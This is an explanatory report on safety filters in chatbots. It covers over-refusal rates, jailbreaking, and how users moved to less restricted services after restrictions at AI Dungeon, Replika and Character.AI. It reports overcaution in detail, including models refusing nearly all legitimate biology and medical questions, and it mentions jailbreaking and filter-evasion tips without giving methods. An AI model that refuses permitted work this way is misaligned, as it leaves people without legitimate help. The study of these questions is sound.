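# Safety filters on chatbots and the migration of users to unfiltered platforms

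## How chatbot filters work and how users respond to them

A safety filter on a chatbot is any measure that stops it from providing certain content. The term covers refusals that developers train into the model, separate software that blocks or cuts off text, and limits on who may use the service. Large general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, combine several of these. Their filters typically restrict sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, and help with weapons or cyberattacks, though the exact rules differ between companies and change often.

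Many other services have fewer restrictions. On character platforms, users talk to chatbot characters written mostly by other users. Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of open-weight models, and some people have turned these models into "uncensored" versions that seldom refuse. If one service refuses a request, the user can therefore usually find another that will answer it.

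Since 2021, several chatbot services have tightened their filters and lost some users to less restricted services. This movement is called migration, and the service that gains the users is called the receiving platform. Migration matters because a filter acts only on the service that runs it. If the people who leave encounter the same harmful content elsewhere, or worse, the filter has moved the harm without preventing it. How often this happens is disputed, and depends on what the filters block, whom they block by mistake, and what those people do next.

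### From the trained refusal to the closed account

The first layer of filtering is in the model itself. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developers train it further to decline some requests. The user sees an ordinary reply saying that the chatbot can't help. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and the wording of a request can affect the result. A jailbreak is a prompt written to exploit this and make a chatbot produce what its filter should stop. Models differ a good deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a company post on the Astra model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

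Outright refusals work poorly in fields such as biology and computer security, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI therefore judged GPT-5's answers during training by whether they were safe, so a user may get a partial reply where an older model would have refused.

Companies then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful test requests without a system prompt. With a near-final version of the instructions used on claude.ai, the consumer site, it responded harmlessly to 99.53%. These instructions also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, from zero to 0.34%.

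The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the user's request, or the reply as the model writes it, and step in when they detect a forbidden topic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier fired on Fable 5, the model before Fable 5.1, the system passed the request to Opus 5, a weaker model that could give less help to someone planning harm. Anthropic deliberately set the boundary with a safety margin, so the classifier also caught questions that were very likely innocent. Some blocks come before the model has written anything and some after. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026) counted 305 refusals on one set of medical questions, of which 266 were empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had then blocked.

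The remaining restrictions depend on who the user is. OpenAI reviews activity both in real time and afterward, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk, so two people can type the same question and get different answers. Companies can also close accounts or set age limits. Anthropic, for example, allows only adults on claude.ai. Any such rule needs some form of age assurance, meaning a check or estimate of whether a user is an adult. Both companies also give vetted professionals fuller access in biology or security. Bans and age limits matter for migration because a user who loses an account has to find another way in, go to another service or give up, whereas a user who is refused an answer can ask something else.

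### How often filters block harmless requests

An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless or legitimate request. Over-refusal rates measured in 2026 range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the subject and on which filter layers the testers switched on.

Refusal rates are low on everyday sensitive subjects. Anthropic tested its models on harmless requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 declined 0.34% of them, Opus 5 0.47% and Sonnet 5 1.54%. The tests excluded the production classifiers, so these rates reflect only the model and its instructions. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, also found low rates. GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 0.06% and Gemini-3-Flash none. GPT-4o's refusals were concentrated in Swahili (a 1.5% refusal rate) and Zulu (2%). The test counted a reply as a refusal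 only if the model declined outright and gave no useful information, so these rates exclude vague or evasive answers.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In the July evaluation, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 items (99.4%) on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. The evaluation used the programming interface, and across all 1,945 refusals the system never reported an answer from the weaker model that was meant to take over.

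An earlier test found the same severity in the models themselves. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave biological research prompts to several companies' models, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones. That figure is rough because it rests on 12 prompts with five trials each. Across all prompts, benign or not, Opus 4.7 refused 97.2%, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none, a gap too wide to be an accident of sampling. A biologist whose ordinary question was refused could have got an answer by switching to another service.

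In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing, mainly on everyday health and educational questions. Security filters have stayed broad. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, found that Fable 5.1 refused 40.93% of items and the newer Opus 5.5 refused 41.36%. Nearly all the refusals carried a notice about forbidden cyber content. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Every refusal by a provider in that test came from a Claude model.

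When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a tougher mix of work, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to the weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and security questions. Most people rarely triggered the filter, but people in certain fields triggered it nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from an average rate who has a reason to leave.

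A safe model does not necessarily refuse more harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models that directed a simulated care robot. They refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and across the whole group, the models that obeyed fewer dangerous instructions did not refuse more harmless ones. Within a single family of models, however, the safer models did refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, refused 33.5% of them, well above other Claude models. The setting is narrow, but the results suggest that much over-refusal comes from how a developer has tuned a model, and that tuning can reduce it.

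### People with legitimate needs

Interviews with users give a better sense than test prompts of how a block feels to someone who needs the answer. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States, all assigned female at birth, who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Participants had asked about contraception, menstrual pain, perimenopause, abortion law and many other topics, and ten had made health decisions for themselves or someone else based on the answers.

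Six participants raised concerns about biased answers or about censorship that might vary with the user's location. One, in Washington State, wondered whether ChatGPT may tell people in some states how to induce an abortion. Some participants living where abortion is legal expected a chatbot to refuse such questions indirectly. A woman in Ohio, who had used a chatbot to ask about bleeding during an abortion at home, said the usual reply was to see a healthcare provider.

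The study is thin evidence about refusals. It is mainly about privacy, it didn't measure a refusal rate, and 17 of the 18 participants considered the information they got accurate and up to date. Fear of prosecution also deterred far more people than filters did. Six of the nine participants in states with bans gave legal risk as their main reason for not asking about abortion. But the interviews also found people whom a count of refusals would miss, who had an ordinary medical need but never asked about it because they assumed that the chatbot wouldn't answer or that asking was unsafe.

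### Objections to hidden and changing rules

Users who complain about a filter may not want it removed, as a study of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, suggests. Sora makes videos from written prompts and is not a chatbot, but its users meet the same kind of block. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 comments under 41 Sora videos. Commenters complained that the system had blocked innocent videos without a reason, that it allowed something one day and not the next, and that they had nowhere to appeal.

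Shen and colleagues concluded that many users object to how opaque moderation is, not to moderation itself. Good evidence for this is that the same community that traded tips for getting around the filter also scolded people for using celebrities' faces without consent or for mocking the dead. But at least one commenter wanted every content rule removed. The researchers give no counts, so "many" could mean a large majority or a vocal few. They also used only public comments in English and excluded very short ones.

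Experience with Fable 5 fits their reading. At first, Anthropic did not show users when some of the model's safeguards had acted. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted the company's apology on his weblog (Willison, 2026). In it, Anthropic explains that hidden safeguards could be narrower and ship sooner, calls the choice "the wrong tradeoff", and promises to show users every fallback and to return a reason with each refusal on its API.

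The rules have also kept changing. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new security classifier, it acknowledged that the change would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the biology filter became looser in August. Users may still have no way to tell why a request was blocked. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between a sure reward and a gamble, reports that Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls on one task when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The refusal code gave no reason. A block like that does not show users what the company forbids, but they may well learn from it that rewording a request works.

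### Comply, jailbreak, move or quit

When a filter blocks a request, the user can respond in four ways. They can comply, either by moving on to something else or by settling for a weaker answer. They can stay on the service and try a jailbreak. They can switch to a service with fewer limits. Or they can stop using chatbots for that purpose.

The way a chatbot refuses probably affects whether users switch platforms. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops interacting. It recommends that a refusal acknowledge the person's position and offer a next step. Convenience will also matter. Some participants in the reproductive health study already checked one chatbot's answers against another's, and people like them can switch in a few seconds.

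Users also combine these responses. One person may comply at work and use a companion chatbot at night, or try jailbreaks for a month before leaving. Any classification has to simplify this, usually by sorting people by their main response.

### Counting exposure on every service

To judge a filter, it is not enough to count harmful replies on the service that introduced it. That number will nearly always fall, if only because some of the users have gone. The better measure is net exposure, the harmful content that all affected users meet on every service together. Per user, it is

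H = s·h_s + j·h_j + m·h_m

Here s, j and m are the shares of the original users who stay and comply, who jailbreak, and who move. Each h is the corresponding group's average exposure after the change, such as the number of harmful replies a person sees per day. The remaining users quit, and their exposure counts as zero. The filter helps when H is lower than h_0, the average exposure before the filter.

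An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that exposure was 0.40 before the filter. It falls to 0.15 for those who stay, and it is 0.65 for those who move, because the receiving platform has weaker protections. Nobody jailbreaks and nobody quits, so the share who stay is 1 − m. Then

H = 0.15 × (1 − m) + 0.65 × m = 0.15 + 0.50m

This is below 0.40 as long as m is below 0.50. The filter therefore lowers total exposure unless at least half of users move away, even though each person who moves ends up worse off.

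If movers also spend twice as long on the new service, and harmful replies arrive at the same rate per hour, their exposure doubles to 1.30 and H becomes 0.15 + 1.15m. The tolerable share of users who move then drops to about 22%, less than half its previous value. Arguments about migration can easily overlook this effect of time spent.

Users who jailbreak the chatbot or quit have a smaller effect on the share of users who can move to unfiltered platforms before the filter stops helping. In the first version of the example, if 10% of users jailbreak and still encounter harmful content at the old level of 0.40, the filter helps only if fewer than 45% move. If 10% quit instead, the limit rises to 53%.

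The formula counts a user who quits as a success even if she had a medical question that was never answered, so the harm done by over-refusal has to be measured separately. An average can also hide a bad result for a few people. Few would accept a filter that spares a million adults an unpleasant reply but sends a hundred suicidal teenagers to a platform with no safeguards, yet it might score well on H.

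### Displacement or friction

One side of the dispute holds that filters mostly displace harm. The people who hit a filter most often are those who most want what it blocks, so they have the strongest motive to look elsewhere, and alternatives are cheap and easy to find. On those platforms, they may have weaker protections and spend more time, and the company that turned them away can no longer notice when they are in trouble or point them to help. In the formula, on this view, m is high among the people who matter most, and h_m is well above h_0.

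The other side holds that friction prevents most of the harm. Much harmful content reaches people who were only curious or whose conversation drifted toward it. Few of them will search for a new service, open an account and give up their saved chats to continue, because each step deters some of them. A filter also protects users who never wanted the content and so have no reason to leave. On this view, m is small and nearly everyone gets the reduction from h_0 to h_s.

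Both accounts are plausible, and both could be right about different users of the same service. Settling the dispute depends on knowing how many people move to unfiltered platforms, what they encounter there and how long they stay. Safety tests of character platforms give some idea of what users encounter, and studies of displacement outside chatbots are relevant to how many move.

For chatbots, the numbers are hard to get. No research panel follows the same people across services. A company can see that an account has become inactive, but not whether its owner moved to a rival or stopped using chatbots, and the formula treats those outcomes as opposites. The rival sees a new account but usually does not know where its owner came from. Jailbreakers have good reason to look like ordinary users, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computer may leave no record with any service.

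Researchers and journalists rely on indirect evidence of migration. Traffic figures from outside firms are estimates, and they measure visits more reliably than numbers of people. A jump in visits to a less restricted site in the week after a ban suggests migration, but advertising, press coverage or a new feature could also cause it. Posts on Reddit, where users of many of these services gather, show that some people left and why they say they did. But people choose whether to post, and those who were not bothered by a refusal have little reason to write about it. The Sora researchers note the same limit in their own data, which left out silent viewers and private reactions. Judging by complaints therefore tends to overstate how many people resist a filter, and complaints cannot be used to calculate the share who move.

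## AI Dungeon in 2021 and Replika in 2023: the first large departures

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in December 2019, and within two months it had more than a million players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. When Latitude added a filter in April 2021, many players revolted, and thousands of people joined the online community of a rival that had no product yet. Two years later Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its sexual features. The evidence of how the restriction affected users is better for Replika than for AI Dungeon, but the evidence of where they went is not.

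### What the AI Dungeon filter was for

Latitude built the filter to stop sexual stories about children. The company used OpenAI's models, including, from July 2020, GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as a paid service. OpenAI required most customers to filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content but had exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In April 2021, OpenAI's new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

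Latitude gives a different account of how this began. In a later apology, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, it says it noticed players publishing such stories early in 2021 and approached OpenAI itself. Both accounts describe the same kind of content and show that OpenAI had the power. OpenAI changed its policy and gave Latitude a choice between writing its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude rushed to write its own because it believed OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

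The model itself wrote some of the offending text. Players had noticed from the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* cites users who saw sexual content they hadn't prompted. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude's review later found more in OpenAI's underlying model. A filter on such a system therefore also protects players who never asked for the content, but Latitude also banned some players for text they hadn't written.

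### Blocked stories and private reading

Latitude switched on a test version of the filter on April 26 without telling anyone. Players got an error message in the middle of their stories and began guessing why. The next day the company explained that it was targeting sexual or suggestive content involving minors, and promised to keep allowing violence, profanity and consensual sex between adults.

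The filter served that aim poorly. A mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger a warning. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that, while playing a mother, they couldn't get the game to mention the children, even to hug them goodbye before work. The filter also flagged the same player's story about a ballerina's twisted ankle after a swear word. Other players posted screenshots of text the filter should have caught but missed.

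Wrongly blocked text annoyed players, but they seem to have been angrier that Latitude's staff read their private stories. Staff reviewed flagged text, including stories that players had never published. They stopped reading if the flag looked wrong, but otherwise they might read the player's other stories too. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, said this happened in "very few cases". That didn't reassure people who had treated the game as a diary. One player who had used it to work through childhood sexual abuse told Vice that the monitoring was like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom, and that the changes didn't feel designed to protect victims.

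A large share of play was sexual, so many players had reason to fear a reviewer. In *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), a pseudonymous security researcher analysed 188,000 adventures started over four days in April. The researcher had obtained them through a security flaw, and Latitude later confirmed the access in AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*. The researcher classed 31.4% of the adventures as explicit because the player had typed at least one word with only a sexual meaning. Including words that can be innocent or sexual raised the share to 46.3%.

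The researcher considered both figures minimums because the word list was incomplete. That is reasonable for the lower figure, but the higher one could also be too high, since a single ambiguous word was enough to count an adventure. Both are shares of adventures, not players, and neither measures how much of the material involved minors. Still, they suggest that a filter aimed at a narrow category of content worried a much larger group of users, who were writing about adults and no longer trusted the company to distinguish their stories from those involving minors.

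### NovelAI and Latitude's retreat

NovelAI, a new rival, recruited dissatisfied players. Within days of Latitude's announcement, its server on Discord, a group chat service, grew from zero to more than 6,000 members, according to Utah Business. Over the same weeks, AI Dungeon's rating in the Google Play store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. NovelAI built its service on GPT-Neo, an open-weight model, so OpenAI had no say in what its users wrote. The restriction that players were leaving had come from OpenAI, Latitude's supplier, and a rival with the same supplier would have been of little use to them.

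The figure of 6,000 was large compared with AI Dungeon's daily traffic, which was more than 20,000 players at the time according to OpenAI's website, but tiny compared with the million or more people who had ever played. It is good evidence that people wanted to leave, but only weak evidence of how many did, because joining a chat server is free. Some members were probably just curious, and others may have kept playing AI Dungeon while they waited, since NovelAI hadn't yet released even an early test version.

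Even less is known about what the players who left went on to write. Those who wanted sexual stories about children had the strongest motive to move to a service beyond OpenAI's reach, and they may have been a small or a significant part of the 6,000. None of these accounts compares the amount of such material on the two services, so it is unknown whether the filter reduced it or moved it from one to the other.

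Latitude soon dropped much of what had driven players away. In August 2021 it ended the human review of private stories. That month, according to Techdirt, it also agreed with OpenAI that Latitude's own models would handle any request OpenAI's filter flagged, so the player could continue, though with slower processing. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content about minors, which the filter was meant to enforce, but players who had left because the filter blocked mentions of laptops or romance between adults had less reason to stay away. Latitude later changed its main AI provider and stopped depending on a single one.

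### Replika removes erotic roleplay

Luka, an American company, markets Replika as a companion that is always ready to listen. About half of its users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Paying subscribers could have sexual conversations with it, which users called erotic roleplay.

According to De Freitas and colleagues, Italy's data protection authority told Replika on February 3, 2023, to stop using the data of people in Italy immediately. It cited reports that the app let minors reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika's developer, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide, so the chatbot now answered erotic messages with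 "let's change the subject" instead of responding in kind.

Subscribers didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit and Discord, some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection by a partner, and moderators of Reddit's Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Luka's chief executive later conceded to users that their Replika had changed: "its personality was gone, and gone was your unique relationship" (quoted in Fabes, 2026, *Me and My Bot*).

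The complaint was about more than sex, and later evidence supports this. Fabes used three language models to sort 5,504 Reddit posts from communities devoted to companion chatbots. Among 970 posts about the poster's relationship with a chatbot, the main subject was sexual content in 8%, companionship in roughly 46% and romance in roughly 46%. The search terms favoured words of attachment, so the sample probably understates sexual use. It also covers several apps and years, so it cannot show what Replika's subscribers valued in 2023. Still, a company could easily believe it was switching off one feature while its users felt that their partner's character had changed.

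On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 go back to the earlier version of Replika, which included erotic roleplay. Newer users didn't get that option. Italy's regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

People who wanted to leave Replika had many alternatives. De Freitas and colleagues describe a market with dozens of companion apps, including Anima, Chai and Character.AI, and Fabes's sample includes Reddit communities for Nomi, Kindroid and Paradot. Neither study counted how many Replika users moved to any of these apps, so the size of the migration and each rival's share of it are unknown. In Fabes's data, 21% of posts about the user's own chatbot fell under a heading that covers switching or comparing apps, but that heading also covers personality changes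 and memory problems. The early restoration must have kept some people who would otherwise have left.

### Measuring the loss

De Freitas and colleagues did measure how attached users were and how they reacted. They first surveyed 101 people from Reddit communities for Replika users, who rated their closeness to their Replika and to others, including a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a relative and a favourite brand. These users felt closer to their Replika than even to their best human friend. In a second survey, users expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing any other technology.

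The researchers treated the February update as a natural experiment and compared Reddit posts from before and after it. The daily share of negative posts rose significantly and stayed higher for nearly a month, according to a review, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. The review also describes a survey from shortly after the update, in which users who felt more strongly that their chatbot had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health.

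That correlation could reflect the reverse effect, because people already in distress may be quicker to see a chatbot as changed. De Freitas and colleagues therefore added controlled experiments, which they report established a causal effect. One tested Luka's own remedy, the option to restore the earlier companion. They reasoned that people who can have the old companion back should not feel that they have lost it, and so should mourn less.

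In 2026 the team published an extended version of the work in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The analysis grew to 54,861 posts and included a second event, OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports that, from the 30 days before each change to the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

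Replika's rise was about twice as large, 25 percentage points against 13, but the two changes differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Replika is an app for intimate relationships, while ChatGPT is a general assistant. Luka acted without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised its new model in advance, and only Replika's change was a safety restriction. De Freitas also told Boles that Reddit users are self-selected and probably react more strongly than the average person, and that posts are not clinical assessments. The figures still show that a large part of the public conversation turned negative, and that some users were distressed about a relationship rather than value for money.

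### What Soulmate's users did next

A user grieving for a companion may leave in anger, or may stay because the companion exists nowhere else. Users of Soulmate, another companion app, did not have that choice, because its owners shut it down after organisational changes, with about a week's notice. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of its users around the time of the closure. Most described a complicated loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death. Users often tried to recreate the companion on another platform, according to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

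This is the most direct sign in these cases that attached users take a relationship with them rather than simply look for a similar product. Such a user would probably want the new service to allow everything the old one did, which favours platforms with few restrictions. But Soulmate closed for business reasons, so its users weren't escaping a filter, and none of them could choose to stay. The 58 respondents were also volunteers who cared enough to write about the closure, so we can't use their answers to estimate what share of all users rebuilt a companion elsewhere.

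### Thirty disruptions compared

Each of these studies covers one or two events. To learn whether the pattern is general, Do and colleagues searched for changes that companies had made to chatbots people already had a relationship with. They started from 79 apps with at least a million downloads each and added services that had since closed. They found 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

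Fifteen of the 30 events had a safety or regulatory reason, 11 a commercial one and five a technical one, with one event counted twice. The safety group is broad. It includes Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and Character.AI's age limit, but also Character.AI's deletion of characters after copyright claims, the removal of an app from Apple's store, and an AI supplier's terms that cut off Janitor AI, a character platform, much as OpenAI's policy had bound Latitude. Five of the 15 restricted what users could say or receive, which is the closest match to a content filter. The companies did not give adequate advance notice in any of those five.

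To measure reactions, the researchers used the 19 events with a clear date and an active forum. They gathered 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Automatic classifiers marked each one for anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal expression, and a word list scored the language of grief. The team then followed the daily averages with an interrupted time series, a method that projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a break on the day of the change. In simplified form, the model is

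y = a + b·t + c·x + θ·D + ψ·D·t

Here y is the level of a measure such as anxiety on day t, with days counted from the change. The forum's usual level is a, and its existing trend is b. The term x is the same measure on three unrelated Reddit communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant, included so that a week of bad news for everyone isn't mistaken for an effect of the change. D is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on. The sudden jump is θ, and the change in trend afterwards is ψ. For the five measures that are shares of posts, y is the logarithm of the odds, so a jump of θ multiplies the odds by e^θ. The estimate for anxiety was θ = 0.0966, and e^0.0966 is 1.101, so the odds rose by 10.1%.

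The team estimated all 19 events together, so that the estimates for events with little data also drew on data from the others. For an event with average risk features, four measures rose on the day of the change.

| Expression on the forum | Rise at the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% higher odds | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | 5.8% higher odds | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% higher odds | −1.2% to 25.3% |
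| Intensity of grief language | 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

The intervals for suicidal expression and grief include zero. Do and colleagues kept these results because they used a different test, which limits the expected share of findings with the wrong sign to 5%. A rise is more likely than a fall, but its size is very uncertain. The change in odds is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal expression before (an invented figure), an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%, which would still be a worrying number of people on a forum with thousands of posts a day.

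### Which changes hurt more

Do and colleagues rated each event on four features: whether it removed something that sustained the relationship, whether it affected an especially vulnerable group, whether the company failed to explain it in advance, and whether the company failed to offer practical help, such as an export of old conversations, temporary access to the previous model or a refund.

Changes that removed something that sustained the relationship had the most consistent effect. Compared with other events, they brought an additional 45.6% rise in the odds of suicidal expression and 35.2% in loneliness, with smaller additional rises in stress and depression. A lack of practical help came with an additional 49.2% rise in loneliness. These comparisons are the best supported, but their intervals are wide, and the one for suicidal expression runs from 10% to 91%. Oddly, the language of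 grief became more positive after the changes that affected relationships more deeply, perhaps because people wrote fondly about what they had lost.

All five restrictions on conversation content fell into the more damaging group, as did Replika's. In each case the service still worked, but users could no longer do what they had built the relationship on. The researchers did not estimate effects separately by reason, so the average combines new filters with shutdowns for lack of money, and there is no figure for safety restrictions alone.

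Poor communication was linked only to a faster rise in depression over the following days, which is less than might be expected. Vulnerable groups showed no clear difference. Neither result is reassuring, because 19 events are too few to separate the effects of four features that often occur together. A forum average would also hide a strong reaction among a few children on a site used mostly by adults.

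Some of the distress faded quickly, though suicidal expression showed no comparable decline. Stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, a pace that would erase the initial rise in about 15 days. The additional loneliness after changes without practical help declined faster and would be gone in 10 or 11 days.

### What two weeks of forum posts can show

The data cannot show whether the fading reflects recovery or departure. If the most upset users moved to another app within a week, they probably stopped posting on the old forum, and its average mood would have improved without anyone feeling better. Do and colleagues list migration among the possible explanations, along with adjustment and giving up. This ambiguity is crucial for a study of displacement, and 14 days of posts on the old service's forum can't resolve it.

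The rise has a similar problem, because a forum's daily average depends on who is posting. After an upsetting change, distressed users may write more, contented ones may write less, and strangers may join the argument, so the average could go up even if no individual's health got worse. The classifiers were also trained on general forums about subjects such as depression and suicide, and may mistake a post that mourns a chatbot as dead for one by a person in danger. The choice of events also favors finding a rise, because the researchers included a change only if there was a documented negative reaction, except where users lost access altogether.

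Still, several kinds of evidence agree, and they would be hard to dismiss entirely as noise from a loud minority. The rise appears in a comparison with unrelated forums over the same days. De Freitas's team found the same pattern with different measures, and supported it with user surveys and experiments. Moderators who knew their community thought it necessary to post suicide hotlines. The evidence suggests that sudden restrictions on companion chatbots cause real distress in some users, and that it is worst in the first days. Nobody knows how many people suffer it or for how long.

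It is unclear whether the distress counts against the restriction, since people who give up something harmful often feel worse for a while. If a user's bond with a chatbot was crowding out human company, a painful break might leave that person better off a year later. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, and that the danger is in depending on a company's decisions. Two weeks of posts can't show which description fits more users.

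### Adding the cost of the change

The formula for net exposure leaves this harm out, because it compares exposure before the filter (h_0) and after it (H) but ignores the pain of the change itself. Suppose that this pain is as bad for the average user as c additional harmful replies. The filter saves h_0 − H per user per day, so it makes up for the cost after

c / (h_0 − H) days

In the earlier invented example, exposure was 0.40 before the filter and is H = 0.15 + 0.50m after it, where m is the share of users who move. If 20% move, H is 0.25, so the filter reduces exposure by 0.15 a day. With c at 3, it takes 20 days to offset the distress it caused. If 40% move, the daily reduction shrinks to 0.05 and the same distress takes 60 days to offset. A restriction that drives more users away therefore takes longer to justify the distress it caused.

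In practice, nobody can say how many unpleasant replies equal a week of grief, and a good average doesn't excuse a change that contributes to a suicide. But weighing these harms still shows where a company has room to act. Some of the harm in both cases came from how the companies acted and had little to do with what they needed to block. Latitude could have barred sexual stories about children without having staff read a player's other private stories, and a few weeks of testing would have caught the filter's mistake about the laptop. The Italian authority was concerned about minors, but Luka also removed a paid feature for adults worldwide, without notice.

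Luka's partial restoration suggests that exempting existing users is a less painful way to restrict a feature. Earlier users got their companions back, and withholding the erotic feature from people who joined after February 1 caused them little grief because they had no erotic relationship to lose on Replika. But some of the earlier users may have been the minors whom the regulator wanted to protect, so the safety of such an exemption depends on the age checks that go with it.

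## Character.AI's filter on sexual content: from jailbreaking to leaving

Character.AI, a character platform that two former Google engineers founded in 2021, has barred pornographic chat for nearly all of its public life, so its users didn't lose a feature overnight, as Replika's did. The filter seemed stricter in some months than in others, and many users looked for ways around it while they stayed on the site. The case is therefore better evidence than Replika's of how jailbreaking affects migration, but worse evidence of how many people moved, because there is no single date of change on which to base a before-and-after comparison.

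### Complaints from 2022 to 2025

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and soon cracked down on sexual topics, as Weiss and Sternlicht reported in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (2024). By 2023, users who tried to have sexual conversations got an error message about the site's guidelines, according to 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*. The article attributed the rule to the company's duties to investors and its place in mobile app stores.

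Many users who complained said they weren't looking for sex. In June 2024, users on the site's main Reddit forum reported that characters ignored romantic prompts, gave curt or repetitive replies and forgot what had happened a message or two earlier. One told 404 Media, in *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, that she used to choose between several distinct versions of one video game character, but that they had all become interchangeable. Another complained that a Street Fighter character would no longer fight and that the filter kept interrupting play that wasn't sexual.

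Character.AI replied that it hadn't made any major changes, though it said some users might have been part of a test of small adjustments. It also said it would never support pornographic content. If the company was right about the changes, some users were blaming the filter for something else. A cheaper model or a shorter memory would also make characters dull and forgetful, and users can't tell the cause from the reply alone. So complaints about dullness are weaker evidence about the filter than complaints about replies that stop halfway, where the user can see the block.

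A year later, in June 2025, Character.AI's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, conceded part of the point. He told users he wanted a "less overbearing" filter because the app too often blocked "perfectly harmless" things, CNN (2025) reported. One of his examples was a mention of blood in vampire role play (CNN story, as carried by ABC 17 News).

The filter was not users' only complaint. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a user revolt over advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models as well as guardrails. Someone who left then may have done so for any or all of these reasons, and a drop in traffic wouldn't show which ones mattered.

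### Too little sexual content, or too much

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined what people want from Character.AI and what they complain about. Between April and August 2025 they collected 5.76 million character descriptions, the texts in which users say who a character is and how it should behave. They closely analysed 2,468 of these, 1,468 from the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. They also studied 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities.

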